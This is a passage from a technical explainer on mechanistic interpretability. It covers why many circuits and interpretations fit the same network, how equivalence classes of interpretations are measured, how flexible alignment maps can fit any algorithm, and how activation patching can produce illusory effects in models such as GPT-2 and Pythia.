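Both readings are right on every row, yet they disagree about what both hidden neurons compute and how the output combines them.

In this case we can distinguish the two readings with a swap. On input (1, 1), $h_1$ and the output are both 0. If we replace $h_1$ with its value on (0, 1), which is 1, the output rises to 1. The first reading predicts this, because its NAND goes from 0 to 1. On the second reading, $h_1$ counts as 0 before and after the swap, so the output should stay at 0. Agreement on ordinary inputs is therefore a weaker test than agreement under swaps, and some of the 535.8 readings per circuit might fail the stronger test.

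The 159 mappings did pass this test, since IIA measures the results of swaps, but they don't necessarily all contradict one another. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes the OR and a neuron in the second layer copies it. A swap at either neuron then gives the predicted output, and both locations are correct because they are successive steps in the same computation. It is more of a problem when two different algorithms both pass, which Méloux and colleagues also found.

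### Wider layers, more tasks and sparser circuits

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. These are the medians for the narrowest and widest layers:

| Strategy | Layers of 2 neurons | Layers of 5 neurons | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 | about 24,000-fold |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 | about 460-fold |

Part of this growth reflects a larger pool of candidates. In a network shaped like the XOR example, widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raises the number of connections from 10 to 40, and the number of ways to choose among them from about a thousand to about a trillion. Even if the tests reject a larger share of the candidates in the wider network, far more can still pass.

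Training one network on several Boolean functions at once, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. The hand-made network illustrates a possible reason. Suppose we add a second output, $z = \max(0, h_2 - 1)$, which computes the AND of the inputs. The first reading treats $h_2$ as an OR, so it assigns $h_2$ the value 1 on both (0, 1) and (1, 1). But $z$ depends only on $h_2$, and it is 0 on (0, 1) and 1 on (1, 1), so the first reading is no longer consistent. The second reading is still consistent, but the swap has already refuted it. We have to conclude that $h_2$ counts how many inputs are 1, rather than acting as a logic gate, and that the two outputs use this count differently.

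Beyond Boolean functions, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits.

Preferring the sparsest circuit rules out circuits that only add useless connections, but it leaves three difficulties. First, two circuits can tie. If $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$ and the two neurons always have the same value, either neuron alone reproduces the output perfectly, and the two circuits are equally sparse. Second, a circuit that cannot be made any smaller may still have several interpretations. The XOR network above does, even though deleting either hidden neuron breaks the behaviour. Third, the sparsest circuit may omit something the network uses. Both neurons feed the output of the $\max$ network, and a circuit with only one of them leaves out this redundancy.

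### Evidence from language models

Méloux and colleagues left open whether their result extends beyond toy networks. The number of explanations grew with network width, which suggests that large models should have even more. But the toy networks had more neurons than they needed. Two hidden neurons are enough for XOR, and the network in the main example had six. A language model has to fit an enormous number of tasks into its neurons, so it may have little room for spare circuits. The multi-task result gives this objection some support, but a language model has vastly more tasks and neurons than these networks, and we can't tell from the experiments which of the two matters more.

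More direct evidence comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They criticise the earlier study for its simple models and tasks, and for a notion of circuit that differs from the one researchers use for language models. Their own experiments are mostly on GPT-2. They look for a strict kind of circuit, called a *sheaf*, which must perform the task with every connection outside it set to zero. After finding one, they run the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections:

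$$\text{loss} = F + aS + bC + cO.$$

The search tries to minimize this total. $F$ is small when the sheaf does well on the task, and $S$ is small when it uses few connections. $C$ is for completeness, meaning the rest of the network should do badly without the sheaf. $O$ grows with each connection the sheaf shares with an earlier sheaf, and the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much these terms count.

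On the IOI task, this produced two sheaves that both chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, each about 4% of the network. They shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46. As they searched for more sheaves, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a sheaf with just three connections, but the search still found good sheaves after any one of those three connections was removed. So in GPT-2 too, sparsity does not lead to a set of indispensable connections.

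These results show that many small parts of GPT-2 can do the task, but it is less clear that the intact model uses them all. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first sheaf, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 connections remained. The second sheaf can do the task alone, so perhaps the 96 connections it shares with the first are crucial, or perhaps the rest of the network interferes. Chen and colleagues distinguish their sheaves from backups that start working only after damage, and consider having several sheaves part of how the model normally works. A test that switches off 96% of the network can't establish that by itself. The task is also easy, since the model only has to score the right name above one other.

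They also make a theoretical argument. The number of possible subgraphs grows combinatorially with a model's depth and width, and they prove, under assumptions about superposition that they consider mild, that several faithful circuits with little overlap will exist. If this is right, more neurons mean more circuits even in a model that performs many tasks.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives some support to the slack objection. Yavuz tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Patching twelve selected neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone flipped the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases. Patching twelve random neurons never did.

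A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tried them all. The whole group was rarely necessary. On a question about *The Lion King*, where the patch changes "Scar" to "Simba", the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each flip the answer.

Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the final answer's score exceeded the intermediate one's by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz picked this cutoff after seeing the results for one of the models, and calls the finding exploratory. The pattern is also partly explained by the neurons' effects roughly adding up. Two separate subsets that can each overcome the margin need about twice the total effect of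 one, and the margin is larger when the model is confident. Even when these 12 neurons contain no alternative, there may be one among the thousands of others.

In a third study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits were much less different than they looked. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words by copying the word that had come next the first time. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. The circuits for rare words had different connections from those for common words, and more of them, which would normally suggest that the model handles rare words differently.

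They then tested each circuit on the other words. Connections found only for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between rare and common words left the copying intact. Even repeated runs with equally common words gave different circuits that did the same thing.

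To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the networks used different components for each rule. The tests detected differences in both structure and function. They could still have missed an advantage in the Pythia models smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy, or specialisation within a single component.

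When they run a circuit, many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected, and made it hard to see that the circuits differed.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their Pythia circuits shared a large core, while Chen and colleagues found circuits with almost no overlap. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also searched differently. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap directly, and the Pythia search did nothing to discourage it. A core that appears in most runs without such a penalty may just be what the search finds most easily.

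### Counting explanations by equivalence class

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a discovery algorithm draws one circuit from an equivalence class of interchangeable ones. On this view, counting every circuit as a separate explanation is a mistake. Sun and Toneva (2026) develop the idea in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, as a reply to Méloux and colleagues. They consider comparisons between individual circuits or interpretations ill-defined, because one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation can fit many circuits, so they compare whole families instead.

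An *implementation* of an interpretation is any network, or setting of a network's weights, that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

We can try this on the hand-made XOR network. For each hidden neuron, we are free to let either high or low values count as 1. With the two possible cutoffs, this gives eight consistent readings. Reversing the labels on $h_1$ turns its NAND into an AND, and the output gate changes to match. Any network that fits the original reading also fits the relabelled one, so they are a single explanation in two notations. The first and second readings from the table, however, are not equivalent. Consider

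$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = 1 - h_1 - h_2.$$

This network also computes XOR. The second reading fits it, but the first doesn't, because $h_1$ is 0 on both (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a NAND gives different outputs for those inputs. The eight readings therefore form two classes. Counting by class removes the differences in notation but still leaves two explanations.

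For larger networks, Sun and Toneva need an approximate version. They define the distance $d_{\text{interp}}$ between two interpretations as the largest distance from any implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other. Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation in a language model, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with the Congruity algorithm, which doesn't require knowing what the interpretations are.

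Congruity starts with two models. It makes variants of each by changing components that do not matter for the task, on the assumption that this leaves the interpretation as it was. It then compares activations by how well a linear transformation can turn one model's into the other's. In each round it checks whether the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model, and then does the same for the second model. If $s$ is the number of times the answer is yes in $n$ rounds, then

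$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If each model is always closer to its own variant, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If the models share an interpretation, their variants should be indistinguishable, so each model should be closer to its own variant about half the time. Then $s = n$ and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions as small language-model-style networks and generated 100 versions of each, with different architectures and weights. Four of the solutions sort the list, and the other two count duplicates. Scores were high between versions of the same solution. They averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The score therefore reflected both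 the exact algorithm and the broader family it belonged to.

Sun and Toneva then turned to the IOI task, for which earlier work had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This matched the earlier findings, except that two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2, which Sun and Toneva could not explain. If scores like these are reliable, a researcher could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one nearly twenty times its size.

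A third experiment compared the tasks of identifying a word's part of speech and predicting the next token in ordinary text, both within GPT-2. The score over all tokens was 0.48. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions. This experiment had no known answer to check against, and the researchers chose the token groups by intuition.

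They also prove that similar activations can imply similar interpretations, but only within limits. Leaving the smaller error terms together as $\epsilon$, their upper bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \epsilon,$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' activations and each $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. If an interpretation is so loose that very different networks implement it, its $\kappa$ is large, and the bound says little however similar the activations are.

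Congruity indicates whether two models share an interpretation without identifying it, so it answers a slightly different question from the one Méloux and colleagues asked. Sun and Toneva also don't work out how many classes the 45,500 explanations of the XOR network would form. Having so many explanations would be harmless if they all belonged to one class. But if they formed even two, as the eight readings of the hand-made network do, a researcher who found one explanation would still not know whether it was the right one.

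The classes also depend on what the researcher allows. In Congruity, the researcher's choice of which components to change determines which differences count. In the theory, the classes depend on which alignment maps the researcher permits. If the maps are unrestricted, every circuit implements a loose enough interpretation, and we learn nothing about the network by sorting explanations into classes.

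## Why a flexible enough mapping fits any algorithm to any network

Researchers usually train an alignment map with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS), and they usually allow only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs the task.

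### How distributed alignment search works

A small network that multiplies two numbers shows why a map is needed at all:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{4}(h_1^2 - h_2^2) = x_1 x_2.$$

Suppose we hypothesize that the network stores $x_1$ as a variable and then multiplies it by $x_2$. Neither neuron holds $x_1$. The neurons hold 5 and −1 on the base input (2, 3), and 5 and 3 on the source input (4, 1). If we run the algorithm on the base but give its variable the value from the source, it returns 4 × 3 = 12. If we run the network on the base and swap in the first neuron's value from the source, the output stays at 6. Swapping in the second neuron's value, or both, gives 4.

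The prediction succeeds if we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,x_1, \qquad v = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,x_2.$$

If we take $u$ from the source and $v$ from the base and then rotate back, the neurons become 7 and 1, and the output is 12.

We could work out this rotation because we knew the formulas. DAS searches for one by training:

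1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that will stand for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. The researcher makes a swap between a base and a source input in the algorithm, which gives the target output.
3. The network processes both inputs. The researcher rotates the two activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, rotates back, and lets the network finish.
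4. Training adjusts the rotation to make the target output more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many such swaps, the researcher measures IIA on swaps that were not part of the training.

If $\phi$ is the alignment map, the third step inserts the activation

$$\mathbf{h}' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{chosen coordinates of } \phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}),\ \text{other coordinates of } \phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\big),$$

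and the fourth step minimizes the sum of $-\log p(\text{target output} \mid \mathbf{h}')$ over the swaps. All the feedback comes from the network's final output. Sutter and colleagues point out that DAS mostly ignores how the chosen coordinates translate into values of the variable, and that its users take a low loss as sufficient evidence for the algorithm.

The definition of causal abstraction requires $\phi$ to be invertible, but it doesn't have to be a rotation. Researchers choose rotations because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. The theorem shows that invertibility alone is a very weak requirement, even though an invertible map loses no information about the activation. Invertible maps also preserve existing abstractions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that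 if an algorithm already abstracts a network, it also abstracts any invertible re-expression of that network.

### The theorem and the idea of its proof

Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
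3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would lead the network to give it.
4. The network is large enough to match each of the algorithm's variables to a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an invertible map with which every swap gives the output the algorithm predicts.

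The second assumption is the most surprising, but Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability one for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random and they compute with unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail if a model's last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, though in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

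The proof depends on the activations still identifying the input. The map first gives each activation that the network produces a new set of coordinates, called an address, in which any single coordinate identifies the activation. A swap between two inputs then creates a mixed address that belongs to no input. Both inputs can be recovered from the mixed address, so it also determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. The inverse map is otherwise unconstrained on mixed addresses, so it can send each one to an unused activation from which the network gives the required output. The third assumption guarantees that at least one such activation exists, and the network's continuity guarantees uncountably many around it. There are only countably many mixed addresses, so there are always enough unused activations. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

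We can carry out the construction on a network that computes XOR:

$$h_1 = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2, \qquad h_2 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } h_1 > 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

This layer already holds the answer in $h_1$. The second neuron numbers the four inputs from 0 to 3, and the output ignores it. We'll try to fit an algorithm that stores $x_1$ at this layer and combines it with $x_2$ afterwards, although the network does nothing of the kind. We give input number $k$ the address $(k, k)$ and let the first coordinate stand for the stored $x_1$. Three of the swaps then look like this:

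| Base input | Source input | Mixed address | Algorithm's output | Activation we assign to the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 XOR 1 = 0 | (0, 10) |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 XOR 0 = 1 | (1, 11) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 0 XOR 1 = 1 | (1, 12) |

If we fill in the other nine mixed addresses in the same way, IIA is 100% over all 16 pairs of inputs, and many other assignments would also give 100%. But we computed the XOR ourselves when we built the map, and the network only read out the result.

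No linear map can do this. In the first two rows, the base and the source have the same $h_1$, and the source has the larger $h_2$. A swap under a linear map therefore either leaves $h_1$ unchanged or moves it in the same direction in both rows. But to match the algorithm, the swap would have to lower $h_1$ from 1 in the first row and raise it from 0 in the second.

### Small networks, including two with a known algorithm

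Even if a map exists, it may be impossible to find by training, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks the neurons that stand for each variable. The linear map is essentially the rotation that DAS normally uses. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, whose computation can run backwards, and which they could make more complex by adding or widening layers.

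They started with hierarchical equality, a version of the shapes task in which vectors of random numbers replace the four shapes. A network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons learned the task with over 99% accuracy. Since the answer is either True or False, guessing would give an IIA of about 50%.

The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the early layers well but the third layer much less well. A researcher would normally conclude that the network has finished using the two checks by the third layer. With the non-linear map, however, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA even on an untrained network with random weights.

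For one algorithm, which copies the first vector and does all the comparisons later, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists if the assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason for the low IIA. When they trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. The network did keep its inputs distinct, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced identical activations. But in the third layer, the activations of inputs that agreed on both checks were as little as 0.0003 apart, while those of other inputs were at least about 0.015 apart. The activations probably still held the information about the first vector, but in differences too small for a map of this size to use.

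These results don't establish which algorithm the trained network really used. A further experiment does, because Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to use a chosen algorithm. The task was to decide whether "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is true, where P, Q and R each say that a pair of vectors matches. The first algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then combines them. The second computes Q and "P or R", then combines those. By the distributive law of logic, they always give the same answer. At the layer where the researchers had installed the algorithm, IIA was roughly as follows:

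| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Right algorithm, linear map | Wrong algorithm, linear map | Either algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 75% | almost 100% |
| Second | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times. The identity map did too, as expected, since the researchers had placed the variables in particular neurons. With the non-linear map, the algorithms were almost indistinguishable. This is the clearest evidence that the restriction to linear maps made it possible to distinguish the algorithms in these experiments, although the networks are tiny and their design suited simple maps.

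### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the first or second person named is the giver. In the sentence about Mary and John, John, the second person named, gives the drink, so the answer is "Mary". Replacing the variable's value with its value from a sentence in which the first person gives should change the answer to "John".

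Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But the non-linear map fitted the algorithm to untrained models of all four sizes with an IIA of essentially 100%. It also fitted the algorithm to the two smaller models after full training, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models compress their activations into fewer directions, which makes the information harder to extract with the map.

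These results go beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption excludes models that fail the task. They are possible because the invertible map affects the model's output only when there is a swap. Without one, the map's inverse undoes it, and the model gives the same wrong answers as before. Once a swap has mixed two sentences, the map can send the result to whatever activation produces the right name.

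The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map achieved nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. The linear map came close only on the fully trained model, and its IIA rose at roughly the same time as the model's accuracy.

### How complex a map may be

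Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map is more trustworthy, but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself. Linear maps can also pick out spurious features.

They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores in another way, but one who allows arbitrary maps can confirm any algorithm. Anything in between involves a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and researchers have no agreed principle for deciding where to stop. Most people would trust the rotation for the multiplying network, which takes one number, an angle, more than the map for the XOR network, which takes a list of 12 assignments. But if a linear map gives 75% accuracy and a two-layer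 non-linear map gives 95%, there is no accepted way to decide whether the extra 20 points justify the extra complexity.

Whether linear maps are enough is partly an empirical question. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, did store variables non-linearly when researchers trained them to repeat sequences. They stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as linear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues cite as evidence against linear representation, while Geiger and colleagues cite work on such features as showing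 that they are linear but multidimensional.

Interpretability researchers had the same argument about probes earlier. If a simple probe can predict a word's part of speech from the activations, the network has probably made that information easy to read. If only a powerful probe can, the probe may have memorised the answers or computed them itself. Some researchers responded by controlling for how much a probe could memorise. Others reported accuracy together with complexity, penalised probes that took longer to describe, or trained probes without labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of this settled the dispute.

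A powerful probe can do part of the computation itself. Intervening by patching a particular neuron avoids this problem, because it tests whether the network uses the information as well as whether it is present. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can have the same problem as a probe, because a trained map determines what to insert and can do part of the computation.

### Testing the map on new inputs

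The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it from limited data or that it will work on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. One response is therefore to allow flexible maps but require them to generalise.

In the main experiments on the IOI task, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. A stricter test used entirely different names for training and testing. The algorithm could then no longer be fitted to the untrained 410-million-parameter model, which showed that the ordinary test had missed a false result. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

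It's less clear that such tests can distinguish between algorithms for a network that does the task. Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm on the IOI task. In the experiment with the two known algorithms, every input was made of random vectors, so the test swaps used inputs that the map wasn't fitted on, and the wrong algorithm still scored almost perfectly. New inputs of the same kind were too easy a test in that experiment, and there is no standard for how different test inputs need to be.

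A failed search is also hard to interpret. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on the Pythia models, IIA often stayed low for a long time and then jumped. They repeated the main experiment on versions of the 410-million-parameter model from five training runs. One of these models had learned the task, but they found no good map for it. They suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

### Restricting maps by what they explain

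Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps, and if the class includes every invertible map, the network implements every algorithm. They find this acceptable as a minimal sense of "implement" because each map gives a procedure for controlling the network. But they deny that every algorithm implemented in this sense is a good explanation.

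They connect the theorem to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if an object runs a program whenever someone can pair its physical states with the program's states, then almost anything runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, since its maps also satisfy causal requirements.

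Their own example uses the shapes task. The expected algorithm checks whether the first pair matches ($B_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), then compares the results. A second circuit computes whether the first pair matches ($D_1$) and the answer to the whole task ($D_2$), then outputs $D_2$. An invertible map turns the second circuit into the expected algorithm by setting $B_1 = D_1$ and letting $B_2$ be true when $D_1 = D_2$. But to imitate the simple intervention "set $B_1$ to true" in the second circuit, an experimenter must fix $D_1$ at true and also rewire $D_2$ so that it computes only whether the second pair matches. Many people would deny that the second circuit really uses the expected algorithm.

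The choice of maps also affects what we say a network represents. Geiger and colleagues count a part of a system as representing a property if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. If an internal part gets its meaning from its causal role in an algorithm, each additional map we allow adds claims about meaning. With the map above, for example, we'd have to say that the second circuit represents whether the second pair matches, although no single variable in it does.

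The third condition makes IIA look less suitable as the sole criterion. Suppose a network treats one pair of different shapes as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception would predict the network perfectly, but the network would make no mistake by that algorithm's standard. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits slightly worse.

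One way out would be to allow only maps that respect some independent theory of representation. Geiger and colleagues note that such a restriction needs support from outside the interventionist account of causation, which concerns only control. They appeal to prediction instead. If a child solves the shapes task by comparing two judgments of sameness, the child should also solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An algorithm explains a network well if it predicts such cases, and for this the map must pick out parts of how the network itself works. In one study they cite, researchers located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a language model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

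They also point out that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the maps even with reversible networks of many layers. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first vector, but training found the maps without much trouble for the other algorithms, including the wrong ones in the experiment with known algorithms. The difficulty of learning therefore rules out fewer cases than this reply suggests.

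Geiger and colleagues leave open which maps to allow, and expect the answer to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. Predicting a network's answers can't always decide between algorithms either, since the two that the distributive law relates give the same answer on every possible input. Swaps can distinguish them, but only through a map. The two networks might still respond differently to further training, which Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict. To use that as a test, a researcher would need to understand how each network learns.

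## Interventions that create the effect they appear to discover

Limiting alignment maps to rotations makes it harder for a map to compute the answer itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses what the map finds. Even patching along one fixed direction can make a network behave as if a feature had changed, although the feature normally affects the output through another pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

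### Patching a dormant direction

Their smallest example has one input, three hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network returns its input $x$, which reaches the output only through the third neuron. The first neuron also holds $x$ but is not connected to the output. The second neuron could strongly affect the output, but it is zero on every input.

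Suppose we patch from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two neurons, neither of which normally affects the output. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) for the source and (1, 0, 1) for the base. Their components along this direction are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2}) \cdot (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2} = (2, 2, 0)$ to the base activation. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

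The same happens for any base input $x$ and source input $x'$. The patched activation and the output are

$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\ \frac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad y = (x' - x) + x = x'.$$

Here is how this patch compares with others:

| What we patch from 5 into 1 | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
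| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two patches both have an IIA of 100%, so a researcher who looked only at outputs couldn't tell them apart. But the last patch works by measuring a difference in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and writing part of that difference into $h_2$, the neuron that affects it. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of $h_1$ *causally disconnected* and the direction of $h_2$ *dormant*. Patching both neurons in full doesn't change the output, because $h_2$ is zero on the source input too.

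Many such combinations are possible in language models. In each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, a matrix converts the values of 3,072 hidden neurons into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the matrix's output. These directions make up its *nullspace*. If the hidden activation differs between two kinds of sentence along any of them, a patch can use that difference.

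### Name positions and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little.

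The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name position in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. They mainly measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that a patch removed. A value above 100% means the model, on average, came to prefer the wrong name.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
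|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP activation removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in that name. Most of the single direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's nullspace component. That component cannot affect the output by itself, so it must have supplied the difference between the sentences, as $h_1$ does in the small network.

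In the residual stream, by contrast, all three patches worked. "Ignored" has a looser meaning here because later components together read every direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore removed only the part that does not affect where the three name movers attend. The direction also resembled the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Everything earlier layers contribute at a position passes through the residual stream, so a signal cannot bypass the patch as it can in an MLP layer.

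The researchers found the same pattern with 100-dimensional subspaces, which suggests that a learned direction doesn't fail only because name position needs more than one dimension. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random matrices, which contain no learned information about names.

They also found directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, that made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the nullspace part of those directions, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

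This may explain a puzzle about editing facts. The ROME method changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the weight matrix $W$ at the end of an MLP layer, so that $W' = W + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^\top$. For a hidden activation $\mathbf{x}$, the edit adds $(\mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a}$ to the layer's output. A patch along $\mathbf{v}$ from another activation $\mathbf{x}'$ adds $(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,W\mathbf{v}$. Both interventions add a multiple of a fixed vector, and the multiple depends on the activation's component along one direction.

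Makelov and colleagues found that they could often approximate a ROME edit with a slightly generalised patch where $\mathbf{v}$ can have any length and $\mathbf{x}'$ is zero. Without the nullspace part, every patch scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the false fact. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant route, whether or not the layer stores the fact. Hase and colleagues had already observed that ROME works in layers that do not seem to store the fact it changes.

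### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these results as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They argue that inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the nullspace of the next matrix, so a good feature will usually lie partly in it.

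They show that even the third neuron of the small network can fail the test. Its direction splits into two parts:

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).$$

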